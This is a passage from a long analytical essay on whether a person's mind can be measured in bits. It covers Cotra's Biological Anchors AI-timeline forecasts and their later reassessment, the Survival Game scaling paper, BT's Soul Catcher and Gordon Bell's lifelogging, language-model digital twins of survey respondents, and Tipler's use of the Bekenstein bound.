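All of these forecasts leave out the computation needed to train a mind. Meta trained LLaMa-3.1-405B with about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to run the finished model for 300,000 years at five word pieces a second.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, rebuilt the argument around training. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the foundation had asked her when human-level AI would arrive. Her draft report, usually called Biological Anchors, runs to more than 200 pages and is the most careful attempt so far to repair the information-content argument. It estimates when an AI project could first afford the computation to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such a model wouldn't have to be conscious or resemble any particular person.

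Cotra treated the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation went into producing it. The answer depends on when one starts counting, so she used several, which Epoch AI explains in a visual summary:

- **Lifetime.** Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs between birth and the age of 32.
- **Evolution.** Training takes as much as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. Cotra assumed about 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm.
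- **Neural network.** The model does about as much computing as a brain for each second of experience, and has as many parameters as a present-day network of that speed would have. Research on how networks improve with size then indicates how much data it needs.
- **Genome.** The model again computes as fast as a brain, but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

For the last two, the calculation is roughly

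training computation = operations per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

A second of experience is the amount of data a person processes in one second, which for reading is three or four words. Cotra called the number of seconds per example the effective horizon length. This is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. The answer comes almost at once for a model that guesses the next word, but might take years for one that learns to plan a career. Cotra considered horizons from one second to 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, and thought the horizon length was the largest source of uncertainty in her report. She split the neural network anchor into three to cover this range.

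| Anchor | Operations to train, with 2020 methods (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent allows for the possibility that all the anchors are much too low.

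These medians reflect more than biology. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs only about 10²⁴ operations in 32 years, a ten-thousandth of the lifetime figure. Cotra raised her estimates partly because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones, and partly because a low figure would have implied that the AI systems of 2020 were already close to transformative.

She then estimated how much computation a project could afford in each future year, using three trends:

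- Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit.
- The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and level off after falling a millionfold.
- Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP.

She calculated the probability of transformative AI by a given year as the weighted share of her estimates of the computing required that a project could afford by then. This gave about 8 per cent before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

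In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, mainly because she had lowered the target. She had pictured a model that could do nearly all the work of a remote employee, including scientific research. She now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, since that would speed up everything else. An easier task needs a smaller model and probably shorter horizons. Her estimate of the brain's speed had little to do with the change.

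### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, attacked the whole approach in a 2021 essay, calling it "The Trick That Never Works" in the title. He argued that brains and AI systems use resources too differently for anyone to infer the needs of one from the other. He saw no more reason to expect AGI when a computer matches the brain in operations than when engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts of power.

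In 1988 Moravec expected a supercomputer to match the brain's computing power by about 2010. One did, but it did not become a mind. Yudkowsky cited this as part of his case, and according to *Bio Anchors*, a summary of the dispute, he thought Moravec had ignored training. He reluctantly suggested that the right comparison for training lies somewhere between evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and childhood, in which an intelligent brain learns as much as it can from its experience. Cotra's figures put the two thirteen orders of magnitude apart. Yudkowsky also expected new methods to move AI from the wasteful end of this range towards the efficient end, at a speed that no trend line would predict.

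One reply is that Cotra never assumed that brains and computers work alike. Training one enormous network is an unusually brute-force way to make an AI, so the date when a project can afford it could serve as a soft upper bound, because this method should work if nobody finds a better one first. That is a reasonable defence of the anchors, but it no longer treats 2050 as a median estimate. Cotra's readers mostly wanted to know when to expect such an AI, and an upper bound only gives a date by which it should have arrived.

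A second reply is that a lack of computation had been holding AI back. Epoch AI points out that researchers had proposed many successful deep-learning methods decades earlier, but these became competitive only once the hardware was available. This supports Cotra's decision to forecast computation, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's complaint that the brain isn't the right guide to how much computation a project needs.

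### Which inputs held?

By 2026, Cotra's original median looked about twenty years too late to most people who follow the subject. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander examined her assumptions to find out why, relying on John Crox's 2025 report card on a later version of the model. Tom Davidson published that version in 2023. It added the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

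Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation, so they roughly foresaw the huge data centres of the mid-2020s. They left out the trend towards longer training runs, but their main error was underestimating algorithmic progress. They assumed that better methods would make each operation about 30 per cent more useful every year, while the actual gain was about 200 per cent. Alexander estimates that effective computation (operations multiplied by how well programs use them) grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold they expected. On those figures, algorithms explain about three quarters of the shortfall.

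Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the network that began the deep-learning boom. The requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no machine has yet done. But even halving every 16 months is an improvement of only about 70 per cent a year. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and later research found that algorithms improve much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones.

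A rough calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. If effective computation grows at a constant rate from there, it reaches Cotra's anchors in these years:

| Anchor | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
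| Neural network, medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

(Cotra's own dates were later because she expected growth to slow after 2025, and no real trend would stay this fast until 2037.)

For the medium horizon, which had the most weight, the error in the growth rate moves the date by about ten years. A thousandfold error about the brain would move it by five years at the slower growth rate and three at the faster one. Alexander similarly notes that the forecast barely changes if one keeps only the human brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days.

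At the table's faster growth rate, the best models passed the lifetime anchor in about 2025, and nothing on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has followed. The models' effects could still be on the way, since new technology takes time to spread. But Cotra gave that anchor a weight of only 5 per cent, and so far she seems right to have doubted it.

When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, it gave 2030 for AGI. Alexander takes this to mean that the method was sound and one bad input ruined the result. That seems too generous, because the rerun used Davidson's version instead of Cotra's. The 2030 date also matches what people in the field expected in 2026, but it has not yet been tested against events.

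Alexander also reviewed the early criticism. The blogger Nostalgebraist had said that the report mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue. Alexander disagreed, but he credited Nostalgebraist with seeing that such an elaborate model could depend on one or two numbers, and with identifying the algorithm estimate as weak. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had complained that Cotra used single values for important growth rates instead of ranges, which made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those many people now expect.

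Alexander thought Yudkowsky had been wrong to expect a new kind of AI that would make the calculations irrelevant, because progress still followed the scaling trends. But Yudkowsky had also argued that either deep learning would succeed early or people would invent something better before 2050, and that conclusion held up well.

Critics of the retrospective think it is too lenient on the method. Averaging noisy estimates helps only if they have much to do with the answer, and the critics find it hard to believe that the number of nematodes in prehistory affects how long AI will take. They also say that the change Yudkowsky expected did happen, at least in part. From 2024, companies got large improvements by letting models do more computation while answering a question, which Cotra's model of training didn't cover. Alexander had considered this and judged it too small to explain an error measured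 in orders of magnitude. His argument is stronger, because more computation per answer makes a model cost more each time it runs, so the gain can't grow as training did.

A reader, David Schneider-Joseph, found a more damaging problem, which Alexander passed on in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that machine learning was about two and a half orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. The estimate was meant to describe the algorithms of 2020, but most of her comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040. Over 20 years, better algorithms would cut the computation required about 190-fold even at Cotra's rate of 30 per cent a year, and more than three billionfold at 200 per cent a year. Her estimate therefore can't supply the starting point for a dated forecast.

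### Thirty more years for mathematics and coding?

Forecasters were still combining a required size with Moore's law in 2025, but without basing the size on the brain. *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (Zhan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring intelligence by the number of wrong answers a system tries before it finds a right one. The paper called this measure the Survival Game, after natural selection.

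A system's level in the game depends on how often a very long run of failures occurs. Suppose the probability of exactly x failures falls in proportion to 1/x^α. If α is 2 or less, long runs are so common that the average number of failures is infinite, and the system is at the "Limited Level". If α is between 2 and 3, the average is finite but the variance is infinite, so the system can solve the task but nobody can predict how long it will take. If α is above 3, both are finite. Zhan and colleagues call this the "Autonomous Level", because such a system should find solutions reliably without supervision.

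Instead of having language models attempt whole problems, they gave a model the question and the first part of a person's answer, then looked at how highly it ranked the person's next word. If 40 other words ranked higher, that counted as 40 failures. Their models had up to 72 billion parameters, and α rose steadily with size. Extending the line to α = 3 gave 10¹⁸ parameters for mathematics, law and coding, 10²¹ for harder tasks such as medical papers, and 10²⁶ for internet text in general.

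Zhan and colleagues calculated their dates with the same formula as Buttazzo. They took a trillion (10¹²) parameters as the largest practical model and assumed that hardware capacity doubles every 18 months. A model a million times larger would take about 20 doublings, or 30 years, which puts mathematics and coding in the mid-2050s. They gave about 40 years for the harder tasks (it should be nearer 45) and 70 for general text.

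The criterion is an imperfect measure of the ability it stands for, because a model fails if it predicts a different but equally good next word. Zhan and colleagues assume that the number of failures before a particular answer is proportional to the number before any correct answer, but say they haven't verified this. The models also scored better on competition mathematics than on primary-school arithmetic. One likely reason is that the competition answers were long worked solutions, so for most of each answer the model was given the steps a person had already worked out. In the arithmetic tests it had to produce the number without any worked steps.

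Results from late 2026 use other measures. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 43 research-level problems. The score is the share of correct answers, which isn't enough to determine α, so Astra could in principle score that well and still be at the Limited Level. If it were, the Limited Level would no longer mean what Zhan and colleagues said it did, that a system does little better than trying every possibility.

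Their doubts about autonomy have held up better. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. These are research tasks at one company, so they too measure something different from the Survival Game.

The forecast also underestimates progress in algorithms, even more than Cotra's did. Zhan and colleagues noticed that newer models tend to do better than older ones, but they based their dates only on hardware. Cotra allowed for an improvement of 30 per cent a year from better algorithms.

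### Forecasting without the brain

The success of large models supports much of what Moravec and Kurzweil believed. Researchers used far more computation to build far more capable programs, and they did so without first understanding the brain. Progress since 2000 is evidence against the view that hardware would make little difference until somebody discovered the principles of intelligence.

Reaching a threshold based on the brain did not in itself produce any important ability. By 2022, Google's language model PaLM had taken about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, more than a simple estimate of the operations a brain performs in its first 32 years, but it was just one of a series of steadily improving models. LLaMa-3.1-405B could hold a convincing conversation while running at a small fraction of the speed Moravec estimated for the brain, though its training took more operations than the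 32-year estimate. How soon such models arrived depended on how much companies were willing to spend and how quickly algorithms improved.

Later forecasters have drawn the same conclusion. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still estimates the year in which AI developers will have enough effective computation to build an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. To estimate how much computation that takes, its model uses the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can already complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. Forecasters can check their predictions against these measurements every few months, which estimates of the brain never allowed. But AI systems can become too capable for the tests. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its measurements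 are unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours.

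## Can a record of a life stand for a self?

Moravec, Buttazzo and Cotra measured a mind by the parts of a brain or by the computation that goes into making one. Another version of the argument uses a person's experiences instead. On this view, a chip that can hold everything someone ever saw, heard and felt can preserve that person, so the date when this becomes possible depends only on when such a chip goes on sale.

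### British Telecom's Soul Catcher

In the summer of 1996 Chris Winter, the head of British Telecom's artificial life team, predicted that a chip behind the eye would one day record every thought and sensation in a person's life. According to The Irish Times' *A la recherche du temps perdu*, his team expected chips with 10 terabytes of memory within 30 years. Winter nicknamed the chip the Soul Catcher and said, "This is the end of death." He thought that by adding a record of the person's genes, "we could recreate a person physically, emotionally and spiritually."

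The date came from the same kind of calculation as Buttazzo's. The team assumed that the average PC chip of 1996 had about a millionth of the memory they needed. According to Brown, in *Silicon souls*, they also assumed that capacity would keep growing a hundredfold every decade, or doubling every 18 months. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes three decades. Science Musings' *Immortality for everyone on a chip of silicon* (1996) gives the year as 2025.

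Working backwards from 10 terabytes shows how detailed the recording could be:

- 10 terabytes = 8 × 10¹³ bits
- 80 years = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds
- 8 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds = about 32,000 bits a second

That is half the rate of a standard digital phone call and over 3,000 times the 10 bits a second that Zheng and Meister estimate for human behaviour. The chip would therefore have plenty of room for a log of what a person did, but far too little for the raw nerve signals. An optic nerve that carried 10⁸ bits a second would fill 10 terabytes in about nine days, and one bit a second from each of the brain's 10¹¹ nerve cells would fill it in 13 minutes. The chip could have held a heavily compressed record of sights and sounds, but nothing close to "every thought".

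The Irish Times reports that industry observers put BT's investment in the project at about £20 million, while Tiso gives £40 million. Tiso also quotes Ian Pearson of BT as saying that 10 terabytes would fill 7,142,857,142,860,000 floppy disks. That figure is a billion times too large, since 10 terabytes would fill about 7 million disks at 1.4 megabytes each.

The hardware forecast was good. In 2025 the memory maker Kioxia announced a small package of 32 stacked chips that holds 8 terabytes. Ten terabytes of hard disk cost about $500 in 2017. A glass disc developed at the University of Southampton, described in *human genome stored on everlasting memory crystal* (2024), can store up to 360 terabytes. People now keep enormous collections of photographs and video because storage is cheap, but nobody has built an implant that records a person's thoughts. Brown had pointed out that capacity was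 never the interesting problem, since the owner could change the chip every year, or every day.

### Gordon Bell's archive

Gordon Bell, a computer engineer at Microsoft, tried to record his life without an implant. He scanned his papers and collected his emails, photographs, music and lectures. *CyberAll* (Bell, 2000) reports that his whole personal and professional archive took up 16 gigabytes, and that the disk space for it cost $160.

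Bell and Gray (2001), in *Digital Immortality*, described two ways such an archive might outlast its owner. In one-way immortality, a person's ideas reach later generations, as Shakespeare's have. In two-way immortality, part of the person becomes a program that goes on learning and can hold a conversation. Bell and Gray expected two-way immortality within the century and thought successive programs would gradually become indistinguishable from the people they represented. Their main example was a version of Albert Einstein that answered questions, but it consisted of recordings of an actor reading Einstein's words.

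The project grew into MyLifeBits, which also saved Bell's phone calls, the web pages he visited and pictures from a camera he wore. In *MyLifeBits*, Gemmell, Bell and Lueder (2006) counted 245,371 items as of November 2005, totalling 108 gigabytes, more than half of it video. They estimated that someone who recorded little video would save just over a gigabyte a month, so a terabyte would last 80 years. When they started saving television programmes that somebody might want to watch, they quickly filled nearly two terabytes.

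The size of a life's record depends on the recording equipment. Bell's record of a lifetime fits into one terabyte and BT's into ten. Continuous high-definition video, at 5 million bits a second, would need about 1,000 terabytes for 80 years of waking life. The person is the same in each case, so it is hard to treat any of these figures as the amount of information in a self.

Gemmell and colleagues soon found storage "essentially free" and spent most of their effort on organising the collection. Bell had started by sorting over 30,000 files into about 1,500 folders, which became unmanageable. The collection was so large that Bell couldn't remember much of it and would never search for most of it. A screen saver that showed random pictures was one of the most useful features, because it reminded people of things they wouldn't have thought to look for.

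The lawyer and entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt proposed adding the program that Bell's archive lacked. In *Virtually Human*, she calls the archive of a person's thoughts, memories and opinions a mindfile, which software called mindware would turn into a conscious "mindclone" of that person. Rothblatt commissioned a talking robot, Bina48, as an early attempt at a mindclone of her wife. But the mindware would have to do everything that premise 4 of the information-content argument assumes, and a bigger mindfile doesn't help anyone write that software.

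Rothblatt's Terasem movement also plans to test the result over several decades. Bainbridge (2023), in *Consciousness and Culture*, quotes her description of the experiment, in which psychologists will compare the person shown in a set of digital records with software that draws on the same records. Bainbridge tried to capture personality with a questionnaire that collected 200 ratings from each of 5,081 Americans. On his eight-point scale, 200 ratings contain at most 600 bits, or 75 bytes, per person. He considers standard personality measures only a starting point for describing an individual.

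### Why the same inputs don't make the same mind

Professor Rose of the Open University objected in 1996 that the information on BT's chip would be meaningless without an understanding of what millions of nerve cells were doing. One way to make the objection precise is to treat a person as a system that changes with experience. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, uses a model of this kind, which in simplified form is

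next state = U(present state, what happens)

The Soul Catcher would record what happens to a person. Recovering the person would also require the brain's state at birth and U, the rule by which that particular brain changes. The same film affects a child, a critic and a cat very differently, so you couldn't tell from a perfect copy of the film which of them had watched it.

Winter's plan to add the genes is a partial answer, since genes influence both the starting state and the rule. But identical twins have nearly the same genes and often share a home and a school, and they still become different people. In Brunet's model, U is partly random, so even the same start and the same experiences could lead to different people. A replay would also need a working model of a developing brain, and therefore all the hardware and software that the recording seemed to make unnecessary.

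The BT team also imagined giving a new baby the recorded experiences of someone who had died. Brown put this kind of idea to several scientists, including the psychologist Fraser Watts, who told him that experience can't be transferred from one person to another because the brain constantly sends instructions back to the senses. Someone receiving another person's visual signals would see the scene jump whenever the other person moved their eyes. Timing also matters, because signals that build a visual system early in life can fail to do so later. A child who spends the first three years of life in the dark will never see properly.

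A further difficulty is that people reconstruct the past from fragments and from what they now believe, rather than storing recordings. New Scientist reported that Microsoft presented people's tendency to exaggerate, muddle the order of events and forget as a reason to use MyLifeBits. That argument supports keeping an archive, but it does little to support treating the archive as a copy of a person. If a man has spent thirty years telling a story about an enormous fish and his archive shows a small one, a copy that remembers the small fish is more accurate than he is but doesn't have his memory. A fuller archive would include his retellings, and a clever program might work out from them what he had come to believe, but it would then be inferring his state of mind from his behaviour rather than replaying his experiences.

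A person's own words, the obvious evidence for that kind of inference, take up very little space compared with a brain. *How Complex Are Individual Differences* estimates that someone typing 100 words a minute for every waking moment of their life would produce 2.8 billion words, or about 22 gigabytes. Sandberg and Bostrom's model of individual neurons needs 8,000 terabytes, 360,000 times as much. Even the 59 terabytes that follow from Bartol and colleagues' measurements are over 2,600 times as much. Real people write far less than 22 gigabytes. The text of Bell's 97,271 emails came to 0.3 gigabytes.

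### Asking a model what a person would say

Language models let researchers test how much a record of someone's life reveals about them. Researchers give a model information about a real person, ask it to answer new questions as that person would, and compare its answers with the person's own. They call a model used this way a digital twin.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours about their life story and their views. The participants also filled in surveys and played economic games for real money, then did these again two weeks later. In the latest version of the study, the model Claude Opus 5.5 played each participant, without access to that person's answers to the questions it had to predict. These are the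 results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes:

| Source of the prediction | Answers that matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Model with answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with both | 72.8% |
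| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best prompted twins were therefore 92 per cent as accurate as the participants' own second set of answers. Giving everybody the most common answer scores 75 per cent by the same measure, so it is fairer to start from that baseline. The twins then cover about two thirds of the distance from the baseline's accuracy of 59.3 per cent to the participants' own 79.5 per cent. That is still a substantial result, and the twins' answers matched those of their own person more often than those of a model given no information about anyone.

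The twins were built from very little information. An average interview ran to 6,491 words, or roughly 5 kilobytes at about one bit a character, which is a two-billionth of BT's 10 terabytes. When Park and colleagues removed 80 per cent of the transcript, accuracy with the interview alone fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. In the economic games, however, even with the interviews and surveys, the twins predicted people's choices no better than the average choice did.

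Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested twins on less familiar questions. They built the twins from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans each answered more than 500 questions. These twins had done well on the original survey, where *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) gives their accuracy as 71.7 per cent, about 88 per cent of the participants' own consistency. Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and compared 1,784 of them with their twins on 164 outcomes. They scored accuracy by how far apart the two answers were, so a twin that answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person answers 5 gets 0.833.

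| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Hundreds of answers about a person barely changed the twins' accuracy. They did more to improve the correlation, which measures how well the twins predict who will give higher answers than others, but at 0.2 it was still weak.

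Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reanalysed four datasets, including these two, to find out what the twins were missing. In all four, the average of other people's answers predicted a person's answers better than the language model did. They then measured how far each person's answers were from the average. In Twin-2K-500, where people answered some questions twice about four weeks apart, 61 per cent of the variation in these differences was stable, so it didn't come from people changing their minds or ticking the wrong box. Most of the stable part was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander. The model recovered about a tenth of this, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 per cent.

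The models are part of the problem. Ahn and colleagues fitted a simple statistical formula to the same records, and it explained about 15 per cent of the variation in Twin-2K-500, compared with 5 per cent for the language model. The formula had an advantage because it had also learned from other participants' answers to each question, but the records clearly contained more about these people than the model used. Training the models on human answers made them worse at the question-specific part.

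These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Park and colleagues, whose twins beat a similar baseline by more than 13 percentage points. The newer model may explain part of the difference, but the choice of questions probably matters more. The General Social Survey and the interviews both covered politics, religion, work and family. According to Park and colleagues, an interview directly contains the answers to about one in ten questions and gives some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. Similarly, Ahn and colleagues found that the Twin-2K-500 model did much better on people's support for policies than on other subjects. A record seems to help mainly with predicting a person's answers on the topics it covers.

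### Predicting someone and being them

A wife may be able to predict most of her husband's survey answers, but that doesn't make her a copy of him. She can predict them because she has good evidence about him and a mind of her own that can use it. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) makes the related point that every digital twin leaves out some of the person, so its behaviour could equally have come from somebody similar.

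Brunet separates three properties that are easy to confuse: behaving like a particular person, behaving like a human, and being an individual with something to lose. Language models have done well at behaving like a human in short conversations, and survey experiments test a small part of behaving like a particular person. He expects harder tests to involve a judge who knows the person well, such as a spouse, and to last for months or years. The original person will have changed by then. A divorce, for example, may change someone's opinions, and a good copy would have to change as that person would.

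Brunet thinks the copy should have the same range of likely responses as the original, but not identical answers, because people's own answers vary. He also thinks it should diverge from the original only in ways the original itself might have changed. This seems a reasonable standard. The survey experiments fall far short of it, since they compare answers over weeks and the twins learn nothing in between.

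A defender of mindfiles can reply that the tests so far used tiny records, and that enough behaviour may fix the mind behind it. *How Complex Are Individual Differences* gives the best version of this reply. People's brains are mostly alike, so nobody needs to describe a person from scratch. One could start with a model of a typical human and add only the differences. In terms of description length, the relevant quantity is

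K(person | typical human)

which is the length of the shortest program that turns a typical human into this one. It could be far smaller than K(person). The essay points out that genes account for about half of the variation in measured human traits, and that a person's genome takes up only about 125 megabytes, or possibly much less, once a reference genome is available. It also notes that people forget most of their lives and remain themselves, so a lost childhood memory may not matter much.

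But the share of variation that comes from genes shows where differences come from, not how many bits they take to describe. Even differences that take few bits to describe can be recovered only if they affect the recorded behaviour, and it takes at least N bits of behaviour to determine N bits of difference. At Zheng and Meister's 10 bits a second, a person produces about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ bits in 80 years of 16-hour days. That is 17 times Landauer's estimate of what an adult remembers, but one part in 28,000 of what the synapses could hold. A complete record of behaviour could be enough if a person differs from other people mainly in what they know and believe. It could not determine the strength of every synapse unless nearly all of that detail is shared, redundant or irrelevant.

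The real requirement would be higher, because people repeat themselves in daily life and many situations that would reveal something about them never arise. Two systems can also behave alike for different reasons. Functionalism doesn't remove this difficulty, since most versions of it define mental states partly by how they affect one another, as well as by the behavior they produce.

Kurzweil hopes to recreate his father, Fredric, a conductor and pianist who died in 1970. Tiso notes that Fredric left photographs, letters and a few papers, but no digital record. A language model could probably learn to write letters in his style. But many different men could have written the same letters, and we can't tell which of them he was by adding more storage.

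## Is the information in a person finite?

Frank Tipler, a physicist at Tulane University, proposed a way around the problem of the missing records. If only a finite number of different people could ever exist, a powerful enough computer could run all of them, including Fredric Kurzweil, whether or not he had left any letters. In *The Physics of Immortality*, Tipler (1994) expected this to happen in the far future, as gravity crushed the universe towards a final state he called the Omega Point. He thought information processing would become infinite there (*The Physics of Immortality*, London Review of Books). He also thought of the soul as a program running on the brain's hardware (*The Physics of Immortality*, Publishers Weekly).

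Four years later, astronomers found that the universe's expansion is accelerating, which makes the collapse Tipler needed unlikely. But his claim that the number of possible people is finite doesn't depend on how the universe ends.

### A ceiling from physics

Tipler based the claim on a limit that the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 1981. The Bekenstein bound is the most information that a system of a given size and energy can contain:

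I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

- I is the information in bits.
- R is the radius of a sphere that encloses the system.
- E is the system's total energy, including the energy equivalent of its mass (mc²).
- ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.
- c is the speed of light.
- ln 2, about 0.693, converts the answer into bits.

Bekenstein got the idea for the bound from black holes, as *Quantum Shannon Theory* (2016) explains. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in, and so how much information is needed to pick out the actual one. Black holes have entropy too, and it rises when something falls in. If a small box containing far more entropy than the bound allows fell into a black hole, the black hole's entropy would rise by less than the entropy of the box. Total entropy would then fall, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. *Relative Entropy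 and Holography* (2013) points out that the physics behind the bound is just quantum mechanics and special relativity, so the bound doesn't really depend on black holes.

*Bekenstein bound* applies the formula to a brain of 1.5 kilograms, treated as a sphere with a radius of 6.7 centimetres:

- E = 1.5 × (3 × 10⁸)² = 1.35 × 10¹⁷ joules
- I ≤ (2π × 0.067 × 1.35 × 10¹⁷) / (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ × 3 × 10⁸ × 0.693) = 2.6 × 10⁴² bits

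Tipler applied the bound to whole people. A person who weighs 100 kilograms and fits inside a sphere with a radius of one metre can contain at most 2.6 × 10⁴⁵ bits. The number of possible people is therefore at most 2 to the power of that number, which is enormous but finite.

The bound is far too high to use as an estimate of N. It is 91 doublings above 10¹⁵ bits, so using it instead of that figure would add about 180 years to the predicted date, at two years per doubling. It also rules out none of the published figures for the brain, since they run from 10⁹ to 2 × 10²⁷ bits and all fall below it. *The Storage Capacity of Neural Systems* (2014) allows a generous 1,000 bits per synapse and still gets only about 10¹⁶ bits, 26 orders of magnitude below the bound.

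The 180-year figure also depends on someone being able to build the memory. *Responses to contrarianism in AI* reprints part of a chapter from *The Singularity Is Near* in which Kurzweil estimates that an ideal one-kilogram computer could store about 10²⁷ bits. At that density, storing 2.6 × 10⁴² bits would take a computer with about a quarter of the mass of Phobos, the larger moon of Mars.

The bound is so high because it counts all the energy in the brain's mass, nearly all of which is in atomic nuclei and plays no part in thinking. According to *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Bekenstein and Marcelo Schiffer estimated in 1991 that the bound is probably at least a hundred times too high. Ordinary thermodynamics gives a much lower figure. The entropy of 1.5 kilograms of water at room temperature is about 5,800 joules per kelvin, which converts to 6 × 10²⁶ bits. That is within a factor of about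 three of Merkle's count of the brain's molecules.

Physicists still argue about what exactly the bound limits. In quantum field theory the entropy of any region is infinite, because fluctuations of ever shorter wavelength near its edge all contribute. Physicists get a finite number by subtracting the entropy the same region would have if it were empty, and Horacio Casini used this method to prove a version of the bound in 2008. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) reports that some simpler definitions of energy and entropy lead to violations of the bound. But both sides of Casini's inequality can be negative, and *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2023) notes that this makes it hard to say what the inequality means in practice.

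These disputes matter much less for a brain than for a black hole, since the brain's ordinary entropy is nearly sixteen orders of magnitude below the bound. Tipler's case also doesn't depend on the bound being exact. He argued that a copy accurate down to the smallest quantum detail would be the same person. People remain themselves while most of that detail changes, and a sympathetic 1996 mailing list post, also called *The Bekenstein Bound*, described his standard as "overkill".

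### Numbers with endless digits

The main argument that a brain contains infinitely many bits is that some quantities in it, such as the voltage across a cell's membrane, seem to vary continuously. A voltage might be 0.0612 volts, or 0.06123, and its exact value could have endless digits. If all those digits mattered, a single voltage would contain more information than any digital memory.

In 1994 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that endless digits would make a great difference to what a network could compute. They studied networks with a fixed number of simple neurons, each with an activity between 0 and 1. At every step, a neuron multiplies the activities of the other neurons by a set of weights, adds up the results and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. What the network can compute depends on which numbers its weights can be:

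| Weights | What the networks can compute |
|---|---|
| Whole numbers | Whatever a machine with a fixed, finite memory can |
| Fractions | Whatever a Turing machine can |
| Any real numbers | With enough time, the answer to any yes-or-no question about strings of symbols, including questions no Turing machine can answer |

The extra power in the last row comes from hiding an answer book in a weight. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Imagine numbering all possible programs and writing down a binary fraction whose first digit is 1 if the first program stops and 0 if it runs forever, whose second digit does the same for the second program, and so on. No program can generate these digits, but a network that has this fraction as a weight can read them off:

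1. Start with the fraction, say 0.1011…
2. Double it to get 1.011… The digit before the point is the answer for the first program.
3. Remove that digit, which leaves 0.011…, and double again to get the answer for the second program.
4. Repeat until the answer for the program in question appears.

(Siegelmann and Sontag used a slightly different code, with gaps between the possible values so that simple neurons could tell the digits apart.)

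All the answers are stored in the weight from the start, so the network doesn't work them out, and nobody could set the weight correctly without already knowing them. A weight in nature might by chance have an exact value with endless digits, but a random string of digits can't be used to look up answers.

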